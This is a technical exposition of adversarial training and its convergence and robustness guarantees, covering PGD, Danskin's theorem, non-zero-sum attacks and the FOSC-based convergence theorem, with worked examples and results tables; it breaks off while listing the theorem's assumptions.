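# Adversarial training: convergence and robustness guarantees, and their limits for language models

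## What adversarial training is and what a guarantee could mean

Adversarial training is a way of making a neural network harder to fool. At each training step, a search procedure looks for small changes to the training inputs that push the current network towards a wrong answer. The network then trains on the changed inputs with their correct labels. The hope is that it will still answer correctly when an attacker makes similar changes. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists adversarial training as one of three classes of defense that have held up against strong attacks, but adds that it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Papers that present new attacks on text models often recommend it, and a body of theory gives conditions under which it converges. Whether that theory supports the recommendation depends on what "guarantee" means.

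### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot see the difference, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled the altered copy a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the photograph.

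For text, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier errs. One movie review in the data reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". A small network that classifies reviews as positive or negative then gave the two versions opposite labels, though a reader would take both as complaints.

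A threat model is the stated set of alterations an attacker may make to an input. The set must be limited, because if an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a real gibbon, "gibbon" would be the correct label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use the term more broadly, for assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense. The mathematics uses only the set of alterations. For images, the usual set lets every pixel value change by at most some amount ε (epsilon). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For text, Jin and colleagues instead accept a rewritten sentence if a separate language model scores it as similar enough to the original.

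Both sets only approximate the changes that leave the right answer the same. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small human study that about 10% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their label. When Jin and colleagues asked people to classify original and altered movie reviews, the labels agreed 92% of the time. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes are a narrow threat, but defend studying them because a network that fails against them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats, and because a precisely defined set allows precise measurement.

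Jailbreaks are prompts that get a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it should refuse. They lack even the imperfect stand-in. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the prompt. An attacker therefore has no original input to stay close to, and researchers almost always put no limit on which prompts are allowed.

### The min-max objective

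Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one optimization problem nested inside another. For a finite set of training data, the form that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, work with, it reads

$$\min_{\theta} R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in S}\;L(\theta,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i).$$

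Here θ stands for all the network's weights, n for the number of training examples, x_i for the i-th input written as a list of numbers, and y_i for its correct label. The attacker adds the alteration δ_i to x_i, and S is the set of alterations the threat model allows. The loss L measures how badly the network does on one input. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label.

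The inner maximization searches for the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. The robust loss, R(θ), is the average over data points of the highest loss that any allowed alteration can cause.

A low robust loss limits the share of training points that have an adversarial example within S. If the network misclassifies an altered input, some other label has at least as much probability as the correct one, so p is at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. That share is therefore at most R(θ) divided by 0.69. For a robust loss of 0.07, this is about one point in ten. The complementary measure, robust accuracy, is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed alteration.

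The robust loss R(θ) is usually intractable to compute exactly, as Carlini and colleagues note. In practice, training lowers the training-attack loss, which is the average loss on the alterations that one particular attack finds. Because no attack can find an alteration whose loss exceeds the maximum, the training-attack loss is never higher than the robust loss, but it can be much lower.

### One step of training

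A training step starts with a small batch of examples and the current weights. The weights stay fixed while the attack runs. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient ∇_x L lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then takes any pixel that has left the allowed range and puts it back at the edge. (Despite its name, the attack climbs; it descends on the negative of the loss.)

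For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, from a random starting point inside the allowed set. A pixel of value 100 may then range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the attack moves it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

After K steps the roles change. The altered inputs stay fixed and the weights move, by ordinary gradient descent on the loss at those inputs:

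$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\;x_i^{K},\;y_i),$$

where m is the size of the batch and η the learning rate. The next batch meets a fresh attack on the new weights. With seven attack steps, each update needs eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained in this way, using a single large step called the fast gradient sign method. They regenerated the adversarial examples as the model changed, whereas adversarial retraining adds a fixed batch of adversarial examples to the data and trains again.

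### From pixels to words

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers. Tokens with related meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together, and TextFooler finds candidate synonyms by looking for near neighbors among word vectors of this kind. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, so PGD can run on them as it does on pixels. But a PGD step generally ends at a point between the embeddings of actual tokens, and no text that an attacker could type corresponds to that point.

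Text is harder than images because an attacker must replace whole tokens, and Rando and colleagues note that gradients guide such a discrete search less well. Researchers also have no agreed distance for measuring how much a replacement changes the meaning, so the set S has no obvious definition.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Testing a network with an attack gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a better attack may break inputs that survived the first one. One CIFAR-10 network tested by Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The weights and the threat model were the same throughout, and only the search for adversarial inputs changed. The network's true robust accuracy was therefore at most 45.8%, but the experiment does not show how much lower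 it might be.

In gradient masking, a defense distorts the model's gradients so that attacks like PGD can't use them to find adversarial examples, even though those examples still exist. An attacker who knows this can query the model without using its gradients or maximize a different loss. NIST lists ten methods for detecting adversarial examples that one pair of researchers bypassed, and thirteen other defenses that another team broke with attacks designed for each.

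Even an attack that finds the highest possible loss can miss an adversarial example. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the input with the highest loss may be classified correctly while another input with a lower loss is misclassified. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two outcomes. In the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each, so the answer is right but the loss is about 2.2. In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only about 0.7. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy picks the first outcome and misses the adversarial example. Robey and colleagues propose maximizing the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, which fixes this problem but does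 not make the maximum any easier to find.

Trying every allowed alteration would establish whether an adversarial example exists, but this is feasible only for tiny sets of alterations. A twenty-word review with five permitted synonyms per word has 6²⁰ versions, or nearly four thousand trillion. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more modest check that modifies the defended model so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack also fails on the modified model, its failure on the original is no evidence of robustness. If it succeeds, that objection no longer applies, but the original model may still not be robust.

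### Four claims that pass for a guarantee

The weakest guarantee is that training converges. In the usual theorem, the weights converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, or get close to one, but the loss there can still be high. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD converged to predicting one fixed class for every input, although the same networks could learn to classify accurately with ordinary training. If the attack used in training is weak, the training-attack loss can also level off at a low value while the robust loss stays high.

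A stronger claim is that training reaches a low robust loss on the training data. This rules out most adversarial examples around the n training inputs, but R(θ) does not constrain the network elsewhere. A large enough network can fit each training point and its surroundings without learning a rule that works on new inputs. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe this as a dominant problem in practice. They report that on four standard image datasets, networks fit the adversarial examples made from training data but do poorly on those made from test data.

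Robustness on new data is therefore a separate claim, and the one that most experiments try to measure. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8 in the *VanillaBench* catalog (Bunzel, 2026) classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The 75.28% figure is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and even the exact value would be an average over many images. It would not show whether the model would classify a particular new photograph correctly under attack.

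Guaranteeing that a given prediction will withstand changes to its input requires a proof, called a certificate. A certificate shows, for one model and one input, that no alteration in a stated set changes the output, or that the probability of one doing so is at most a stated value. It holds regardless of how the model was trained or which attacks have been tried. It does not cover alterations outside the set, and it does not show that the original output was correct.

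### Three meanings of "stable"

The word "stable" is also ambiguous, because papers on adversarial training use it for three properties. In one sense, an optimizer is stable if the weights settle rather than oscillate or diverge, which is the same as saying that it converges.

In statistical learning theory, stability concerns the data. Xiao and colleagues use the standard definition. Let A be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in at most one example. Write h(A(D), z) for the robust loss, at a single example z, of the weights that A produces from D. The procedure is uniformly stable with constant γ if, for all such pairs of training sets,

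$$\sup_{z}\;\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(D),z)-h(A(D'),z)\big]\le\gamma,$$

where the average 𝔼 runs over the random choices made during training. A theorem of Hardt, Recht and Singer from 2016 turns this into a statement about new data: the expected gap between the robust loss on the training set and the robust loss on fresh examples is at most γ. The condition is demanding. As *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, it takes no account of the distribution that the data come from, so it must hold even for training sets that would never occur. And it bounds only the gap. If the robust loss on the training set is high, a small γ means that it will be about as high on new data.

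The third property is that a trained network's output changes little when its input changes little. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban meant this by "local stability" in the title of their 2015 paper on adversarial training. A certificate establishes this property at one point, and neither of the other two properties implies it. For example, a procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same fragile network converges immediately and has γ = 0, but a small change to the input can still reverse that network's answer.

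## The 2017 argument that training on the worst example lowers the robust loss

After each attack, adversarial training treats the altered input as an ordinary training example and lowers the loss on it. The aim is to lower the robust loss, but a different alteration may be the worst one once the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues used a classic optimization theorem to argue in 2017 that the step still moves the weights in a direction that lowers the robust loss. Their conclusion holds if each training example has a single worst alteration and the attack finds it. Otherwise, a training step can raise the robust loss.

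### Danskin's theorem and the corollary

Take one training example x with label y, and write its robust loss as φ(θ), the maximum of L(θ, x+δ, y) over all allowed alterations δ. If the weights move a tiny distance in some direction h, φ changes at the rate

$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\downarrow 0}\frac{\varphi(\theta+th)-\varphi(\theta)}{t}.$$

When this rate is negative, h is a descent direction, and a small enough step along it lowers φ.

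Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives a formula for the rate. It requires that the set S of allowed alterations be closed and bounded, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights vary continuously with both the weights and the alteration. Let S\*(θ) contain every alteration that attains the maximum. Then

$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

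As the weights move a tiny step along h, the loss at each alteration changes at its own rate. Alterations whose loss starts clearly below the maximum stay below it, so the maximum changes at the highest rate among the alterations tied for worst. If there is only one worst alteration, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that alteration, and training on the worst example is gradient descent on the robust loss.

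Mądry and colleagues claimed a stronger corollary, that reversing the gradient at any worst alteration gives a descent direction for the robust loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Their proof sets h = g in the theorem, where g is the gradient at one worst alteration. The maximum is then at least g·g = ‖g‖², which is positive, so the robust loss rises along g. They concluded that it falls along −g.

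Mądry and colleagues also acknowledged that their setup violates the theorem's conditions in two ways. First, most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the loss has kinks where no gradient exists. They argued that these kinks form a set of measure zero, which training will not hit in practice. Second, PGD finds local maxima, where the loss is higher than for nearby alterations but not necessarily the highest in S. They therefore applied the theorem to a smaller set S′ in which the local maximum is the true maximum. A training step then makes progress against an attacker who stays within S′. But S′ changes whenever PGD ends somewhere else, so a series of steps need not lower any one fixed quantity.

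### The experiments behind it

Mądry and colleagues' remaining reason was that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This was the training-attack loss, which can fall without the robust loss falling, but other results made weak attacks a less likely explanation for the drop. When they restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images, the final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers.

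On MNIST, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The one-step attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% after 100-step PGD with twenty restarts. On CIFAR-10, twenty steps of PGD reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 45.8% and that of an ordinary network of the same design to 3.5%. A third network, trained only against the one-step attack, scored 95.1% under that attack and 0.0% under PGD.

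Training against PGD greatly improved robustness, at least to the attacks available at the time. The experiments could not show that this was due to every training step being a descent step on the robust loss.

### Where the proof fails

Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false. If a smooth function rises in one direction, it falls in the opposite direction. A maximum of several functions can have a corner, and at a corner it may rise both ways. Putting −g into Danskin's formula gives

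$$\varphi'(\theta;-g)=-\min_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} g\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Let g be the loss gradient at one worst alteration. The derivative of the robust loss in the direction −g is negative only if g has a positive inner product with the gradient at every worst alteration. The 2017 proof covers only the alteration that g came from.

Cevher (2023), who co-wrote the paper, gives a small counterexample in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. It has one weight θ, an alteration δ between −1 and 1, and a loss of θδ, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every alteration gives a loss of zero, so all are worst. The gradient in θ at δ = 1 is 1, so the corollary implies that lowering θ should reduce the robust loss, but |θ| rises at rate 1. This disproves the corollary, though the failure may look harmless because θ = 0 is already the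 minimum.

With two weights, the step can raise the robust loss even though another step would lower it. Suppose two alterations are tied for worst, and the gradients of their losses are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). If the attack finds the first, training moves the weights along (−1, 0). The first loss falls at rate 1, but the second changes at rate (−1)(−2) + 0·1 = 2, so the robust loss rises at rate 2. If the attack finds the second, training moves the weights along (2, −1). The second loss falls at rate 5, but the first rises at rate 2, so the robust loss rises again. A smaller learning rate shortens the step without changing its direction, which is why the result of Latorre and colleagues holds for every learning rate.

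### A step that lowers every worst case

Their repair, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), combines the gradients. The weighted averages of a set of vectors form its convex hull, which in the example is the line segment from (1, 0) to (−2, 1). The shortest vector on that segment gives weight 0.7 to the first gradient and 0.3 to the second:

$$v=0.7\,(1,0)+0.3\,(-2,1)=(0.1,\,0.3).$$

Along −v, the first loss changes at rate −0.1 and the second at 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so both fall. In general, the shortest vector v in a convex hull satisfies v·g ≥ ‖v‖² for every g in the hull, so a step along −v lowers all the tied losses at a rate of at least ‖v‖², which is 0.1 here. If the hull contains the zero vector, as it does for |θ| at zero, no descent direction exists.

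A real network may have infinitely many worst alterations, so the algorithm works with a sample. It collects M adversarial examples, for instance by starting the attack from M different points, and computes the loss gradients g₁, …, g_M. It then solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m g_m\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_m\ge 0,\quad \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m=1,$$

and moves the weights against the resulting vector, scaled to length one. If the sample leaves out a worst alteration whose gradient points elsewhere, the step can still raise the robust loss. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, adapted the method to text classifiers.

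Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10 using networks with smooth units instead of ReLU and no batch normalization, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the current batch. They found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. For networks with ReLU and batch normalization, PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher tells students that in practice the lack of descent does not seem to matter.

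The two-gradient example suggests a possible reason. Suppose both losses are linear in the weights and start at the same value, and ordinary training always follows the gradient of the higher loss with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step raises the robust loss by 0.2. The next attack then finds the second alteration, so the second step follows that gradient instead. After ten steps, training has used the first gradient seven times and the second three times. The weights have moved by (−0.1, −0.3), and both losses are 0.1 below where they started. Ten steps along −v at the same learning rate would have ended at the same point.

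Successive attacks can thus do over several steps the averaging that DDi does within one. This holds generally for losses that are convex in the weights, because each worst-case gradient is a subgradient of the robust loss, and subgradient methods with suitably shrinking steps converge even though individual steps can increase the loss. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this argument does not prove convergence for neural networks.

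### When the highest loss is not an error

Robey and colleagues object to the attack, and their objection would hold even if every training step lowered the robust loss. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can miss an error, as it did in the earlier ten-class example. With three classes, the first of them correct, this happens if one alteration gives the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and another gives (0.45, 0.55, 0). The attack chooses the first alteration because its loss is higher, 0.92 against 0.80, so the network is never trained on the second, which is the only one it misclassifies.

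Robey and colleagues also construct a classifier with this flaw. It is linear, with two input features and three classes, and the attacker may move the input by a distance of at most 0.8. The move that exactly maximizes cross-entropy gives a loss of about 0.97 but leaves the answer correct. Another move of the same length makes the classifier err, with a loss of only about 0.92.

The mismatch cannot occur with two classes, because the network misclassifies an input when the probability of the correct class falls below one half, and cross-entropy rises as that probability falls. With K classes, a highest loss below ln 2 rules out errors, and one above ln K implies an error because the correct class then has a probability below 1/K. An exact maximizer of cross-entropy can therefore miss an existing error only when the highest loss lies between those values, which are 0.69 and 2.30 for ten classes.

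A low robust loss limits the share of training points that have an adversarial example, so Robey and colleagues overstate their case when they write that using cross-entropy "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". Their objection matters when training leaves the robust loss high, because the loss can then fall without reducing the number of errors.

Their alternative gives the attacker and the defender different objectives. Let f_j be the network's score for class j before it converts scores into probabilities. For each wrong class j, the attacker looks at the margin

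$$M_j(\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)$$

and searches for the alteration and the wrong class that make it largest. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest margin is positive, the alteration is an adversarial example, and that if it is zero or less, none exists. In the three-class example the largest margins are ln(0.30/0.40) ≈ −0.29 and ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, so this attacker picks the alteration that causes the error. The defender still lowers cross-entropy at the chosen input, because cross-entropy is smooth and a low value does rule out an error there. The attacker no longer maximizes the quantity that the defender minimizes, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

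The resulting attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs one gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. BETA-AT is adversarial training with this attack. Robey and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with PGD training and two published variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method and tested it against five attacks. The table gives the lowest of the five accuracies, which is the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy. It includes results for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and for the end of training.

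| Training method | Unaltered images, best checkpoint | Lowest score under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest score under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

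At the best checkpoint, BETA-AT with ten steps gains only 0.7 points over PGD, and its attack uses about nine times as many gradient computations. The difference is larger late in training, when the other networks lose robustness and BETA-AT's lose very little. Robey and colleagues attribute that loss, known as robust overfitting, to the use of cross-entropy in the attack, but results from one network design on one dataset are weak evidence for such a general explanation.

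BETA has a clearer advantage as a test of robustness. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, thirty steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. APGD-T, an older attack that also targets one wrong class at a time, did at least as well as BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps, so the results support targeted attacks in general more than BETA in particular.

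Danskin's theorem also no longer justifies the training updates in the new game. When the weights change, the worst alteration changes too. In the original problem, this change has no first-order effect on the loss, because the alteration already maximizes that same loss. In the non-zero-sum game, the alteration maximizes a margin while the defender lowers cross-entropy, so the change can have a first-order effect, which BETA-AT's updates ignore. Robey and colleagues prove their guarantee for the solution of their problem and rely on experiments to show that training gets near it.

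### When attack and training never settle

Even an exact attack can fail to produce a robust model if the defender trains on its output for too long. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved this for linear classifiers that predict a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμ_i. The defender minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. The attacker may shift each feature by at most ε, and the worst alteration has a simple formula:

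$$\delta^*=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

The attacker moves every feature by the full ε against its weight. A feature is non-robust if the absolute value of its mean is at most ε, because the attacker can cancel or reverse what the feature indicates about the label.

In each round, the attacker applies this formula to the current weights, and the defender then trains to the optimum on the altered data. For example, suppose a feature has μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. If its weight is positive, the attacker moves its mean for the positive class from 0.01 to −0.01. The feature is now associated with the wrong label, so the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original feature the other way, to a mean of 0.03, and the weight becomes positive again after retraining. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature cannot keep the same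 sign from one round to the next. They also prove that the weights never converge if ε exceeds twice the mean of each non-robust feature, the features' variances are bounded, and both λ and the number of non-robust features are large enough.

The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. All its equilibria share one classifier, which gives non-robust features zero weight. To train a robust classifier, Balcan and colleagues substitute the worst alteration into the loss and minimize the result directly:

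$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. They tested both procedures on artificial data with 2,000 weak features like the one above and a single strong feature that matches the label 70% of the time. The alternating procedure reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Direct minimization reached 70% on both. These are exact robust accuracies for the test data, because the worst alteration of a linear classifier is known.

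Unlike this alternating procedure, PGD training takes only one gradient step per attack. Balcan and colleagues varied the number of steps in an experiment on telling handwritten zeros from ones. With one step per attack, the two procedures were about equally robust. The alternating procedure's robust accuracy fell by about 10 points with two steps and by almost 20 with three.

The results agree at one step because, with the attack held fixed at −yε sign(w), the gradient of the defender's loss equals the gradient of the direct objective wherever both exist. The first step after each attack is then gradient descent on the robust loss, as Danskin's theorem implies, but later steps use an attack that is out of date because the weights have changed. Adversarial retraining, which trains at length on a fixed batch of adversarial examples, resembles the version that failed.

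### With a unique worst case, found exactly

Suppose that the loss is smooth in the weights, that every training example has exactly one worst alteration δ_i\*, and that the attack finds it. Danskin's theorem then gives

$$\nabla R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\;x_i+\delta_i^*,\;y_i).$$

Unless this gradient is zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the robust loss. With random batches, the update follows the gradient only on average, as in ordinary training. This part of the 2017 argument is correct, and the counterexamples do not affect it.

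How small the step must be depends on the alteration with the second-highest loss. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1), suppose the second loss starts 0.03 below the first, so that the worst case is unique. A step of length t along (−1, 0) lowers the first loss by t and raises the second by 2t, so the robust loss falls only if t is below 0.015. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD around the same image, it ended at alterations about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, with nearly equal losses. They took the similar losses as evidence that PGD solves the inner maximization well, but the finding also suggests that small gaps between the highest losses are common.

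Training can also create ties, because lowering the highest loss brings it down to the level of the next highest. In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, the robust classifier gives non-robust features zero weight. Shifting those features then doesn't change the loss, so the worst case is no longer unique at the solution that training should reach.

Finding the worst case exactly is a separate difficulty. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses Danskin's theorem to justify training with PGD, but notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact. A more general version, in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), allows losses with kinks but still requires an optimal alteration. At any other alteration, the gradient can be zero even though the robust loss could still be reduced, and training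 then stalls. PGD gives no proof that it has found the maximum, so a theorem that covers its use in practice has to allow for error in the attack. The convergence rate that Wang and colleagues derived in 2019 allows for this error.

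## The 2019 convergence theorem based on how well the attack is solved

PGD stops after a fixed number of steps, even if it is far from the worst alteration. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure of how much further an attack could go and used it to decide when to stop each attack during training. They then proved a convergence theorem in which this measure limits how close training gets to a stationary point. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input, which is never true of a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss.

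### Measuring how far an attack has left to go

The measure is called the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). Let x⁰ be the unaltered input, xᵏ the input after k attack steps, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at xᵏ. If the loss were linear with slope g, moving from xᵏ to another point x would raise it by g·(x − xᵏ). The FOSC is the largest such rise that the threat model allows:

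$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; g\cdot(x-x^k).$$

The constraint lets every entry of the input change by at most ε. To solve the maximization, write x − xᵏ as (x − x⁰) − (xᵏ − x⁰). Only the first part depends on x. Its product with g is largest when every entry moves the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that entry j contributes ε|g_j|. This gives

$$c(x^k)=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-g\cdot(x^k-x^0),$$

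where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g.

For example, if an input has two entries, the radius is 0.1 and the gradient is (2, −1), the first term is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If the attack has moved the input by (0.1, 0.05), the second term is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the FOSC is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. The first entry is already at its limit, but the second has moved the wrong way. If the attack has instead moved the input by (0.1, −0.1) and the gradient there is the same, the second term is 0.3 and the FOSC is 0. The length of the gradient would be a poor measure here, because it is still √5, or about 2.24, at this corner, where no allowed move raises the loss to first order.

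If the loss is concave in the input, it lies below its tangent at xᵏ, so the highest loss in the allowed set exceeds the current loss by at most the FOSC. Without concavity there is no such bound. At an interior minimum of the loss, the gradient and the FOSC are both zero, even though the attack is trying to maximize the loss. The FOSC also shrinks with the gradient. A network that gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1 usually has a tiny cross-entropy gradient. This gradient masking can bring the FOSC near zero, so that a weak attack appears to have converged even though adversarial examples remain nearby.

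Wang and colleagues tested the measure on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network trained against ten-step PGD. They sorted adversarial test images into twenty groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1, and found that accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as the FOSC fell. They also trained networks with different PGD step sizes. The most robust networks were trained with steps of ε/2 or ε/4, and the FOSC values of their training attacks clustered closest to zero. The loss distributions were almost the same for all step sizes.

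### Starting with weak attacks

The FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network overfits to strong attacks early on. Another possible reason is that before a network has learned much, its loss depends only weakly on its input, which would lower the FOSC for any attack. Wang and colleagues then replaced PGD with the one-step attack for the first 20 epochs, and the final network was more robust.

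This led them to dynamic adversarial training, in which the attack grows stronger over time. At epoch t, the attack on an example may stop once its FOSC is at or below

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\;0\Big).$$

On CIFAR-10, they set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100, out of 120 epochs in total. The threshold is therefore 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100 on. For each batch, the procedure works as follows:

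1. Take one PGD step on every example whose attack is still running, and project the result back into the allowed set.
2. Compute the FOSC of each altered input, and freeze the examples that have reached the threshold.
3. Repeat until every example has stopped or the attack has taken ten steps.
4. Update the weights once, using the loss gradient at the altered inputs.

Wang and colleagues compared this with standard PGD training and with an earlier curriculum method that gradually increases the number of PGD steps. They used a four-layer network for MNIST with ε = 0.3 and the eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They also trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 using Mądry and colleagues' settings. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, under 20-step PGD, and under a 30-step version of the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which maximizes a margin between class scores instead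 of cross-entropy.

| Data and network | Training | Unaltered | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | Standard PGD | 97.61% | 90.62% | 91.03% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | Curriculum | 98.62% | 90.65% | 91.12% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | Dynamic | 97.96% | 91.27% | 91.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | Standard PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
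| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Standard PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

On the wide network, dynamic training raised accuracy by 2.9 points under PGD but by only 0.5 points under C&W. The lower of a network's two scores is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and this bound rose from 45.8% to 47.27%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.3 points. These were good results for 2019, but they predate AutoAttack, under which the best CIFAR-10 models now score about 75%.

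Wang and colleagues also attacked the eight-layer networks with adversarial images made for a different network. Accuracy on the PGD images was 72.02% with dynamic training and 65.60% with standard training. Both figures are within a percentage point of the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so this test mostly measured ordinary accuracy.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns R(θ), the robust loss on the training data, and makes three assumptions.

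- **Smoothness.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes at a rate of at most L_θθ as the weights change, and at most L_θx as the input changes. The gradient with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most L_xθ as the weights change.
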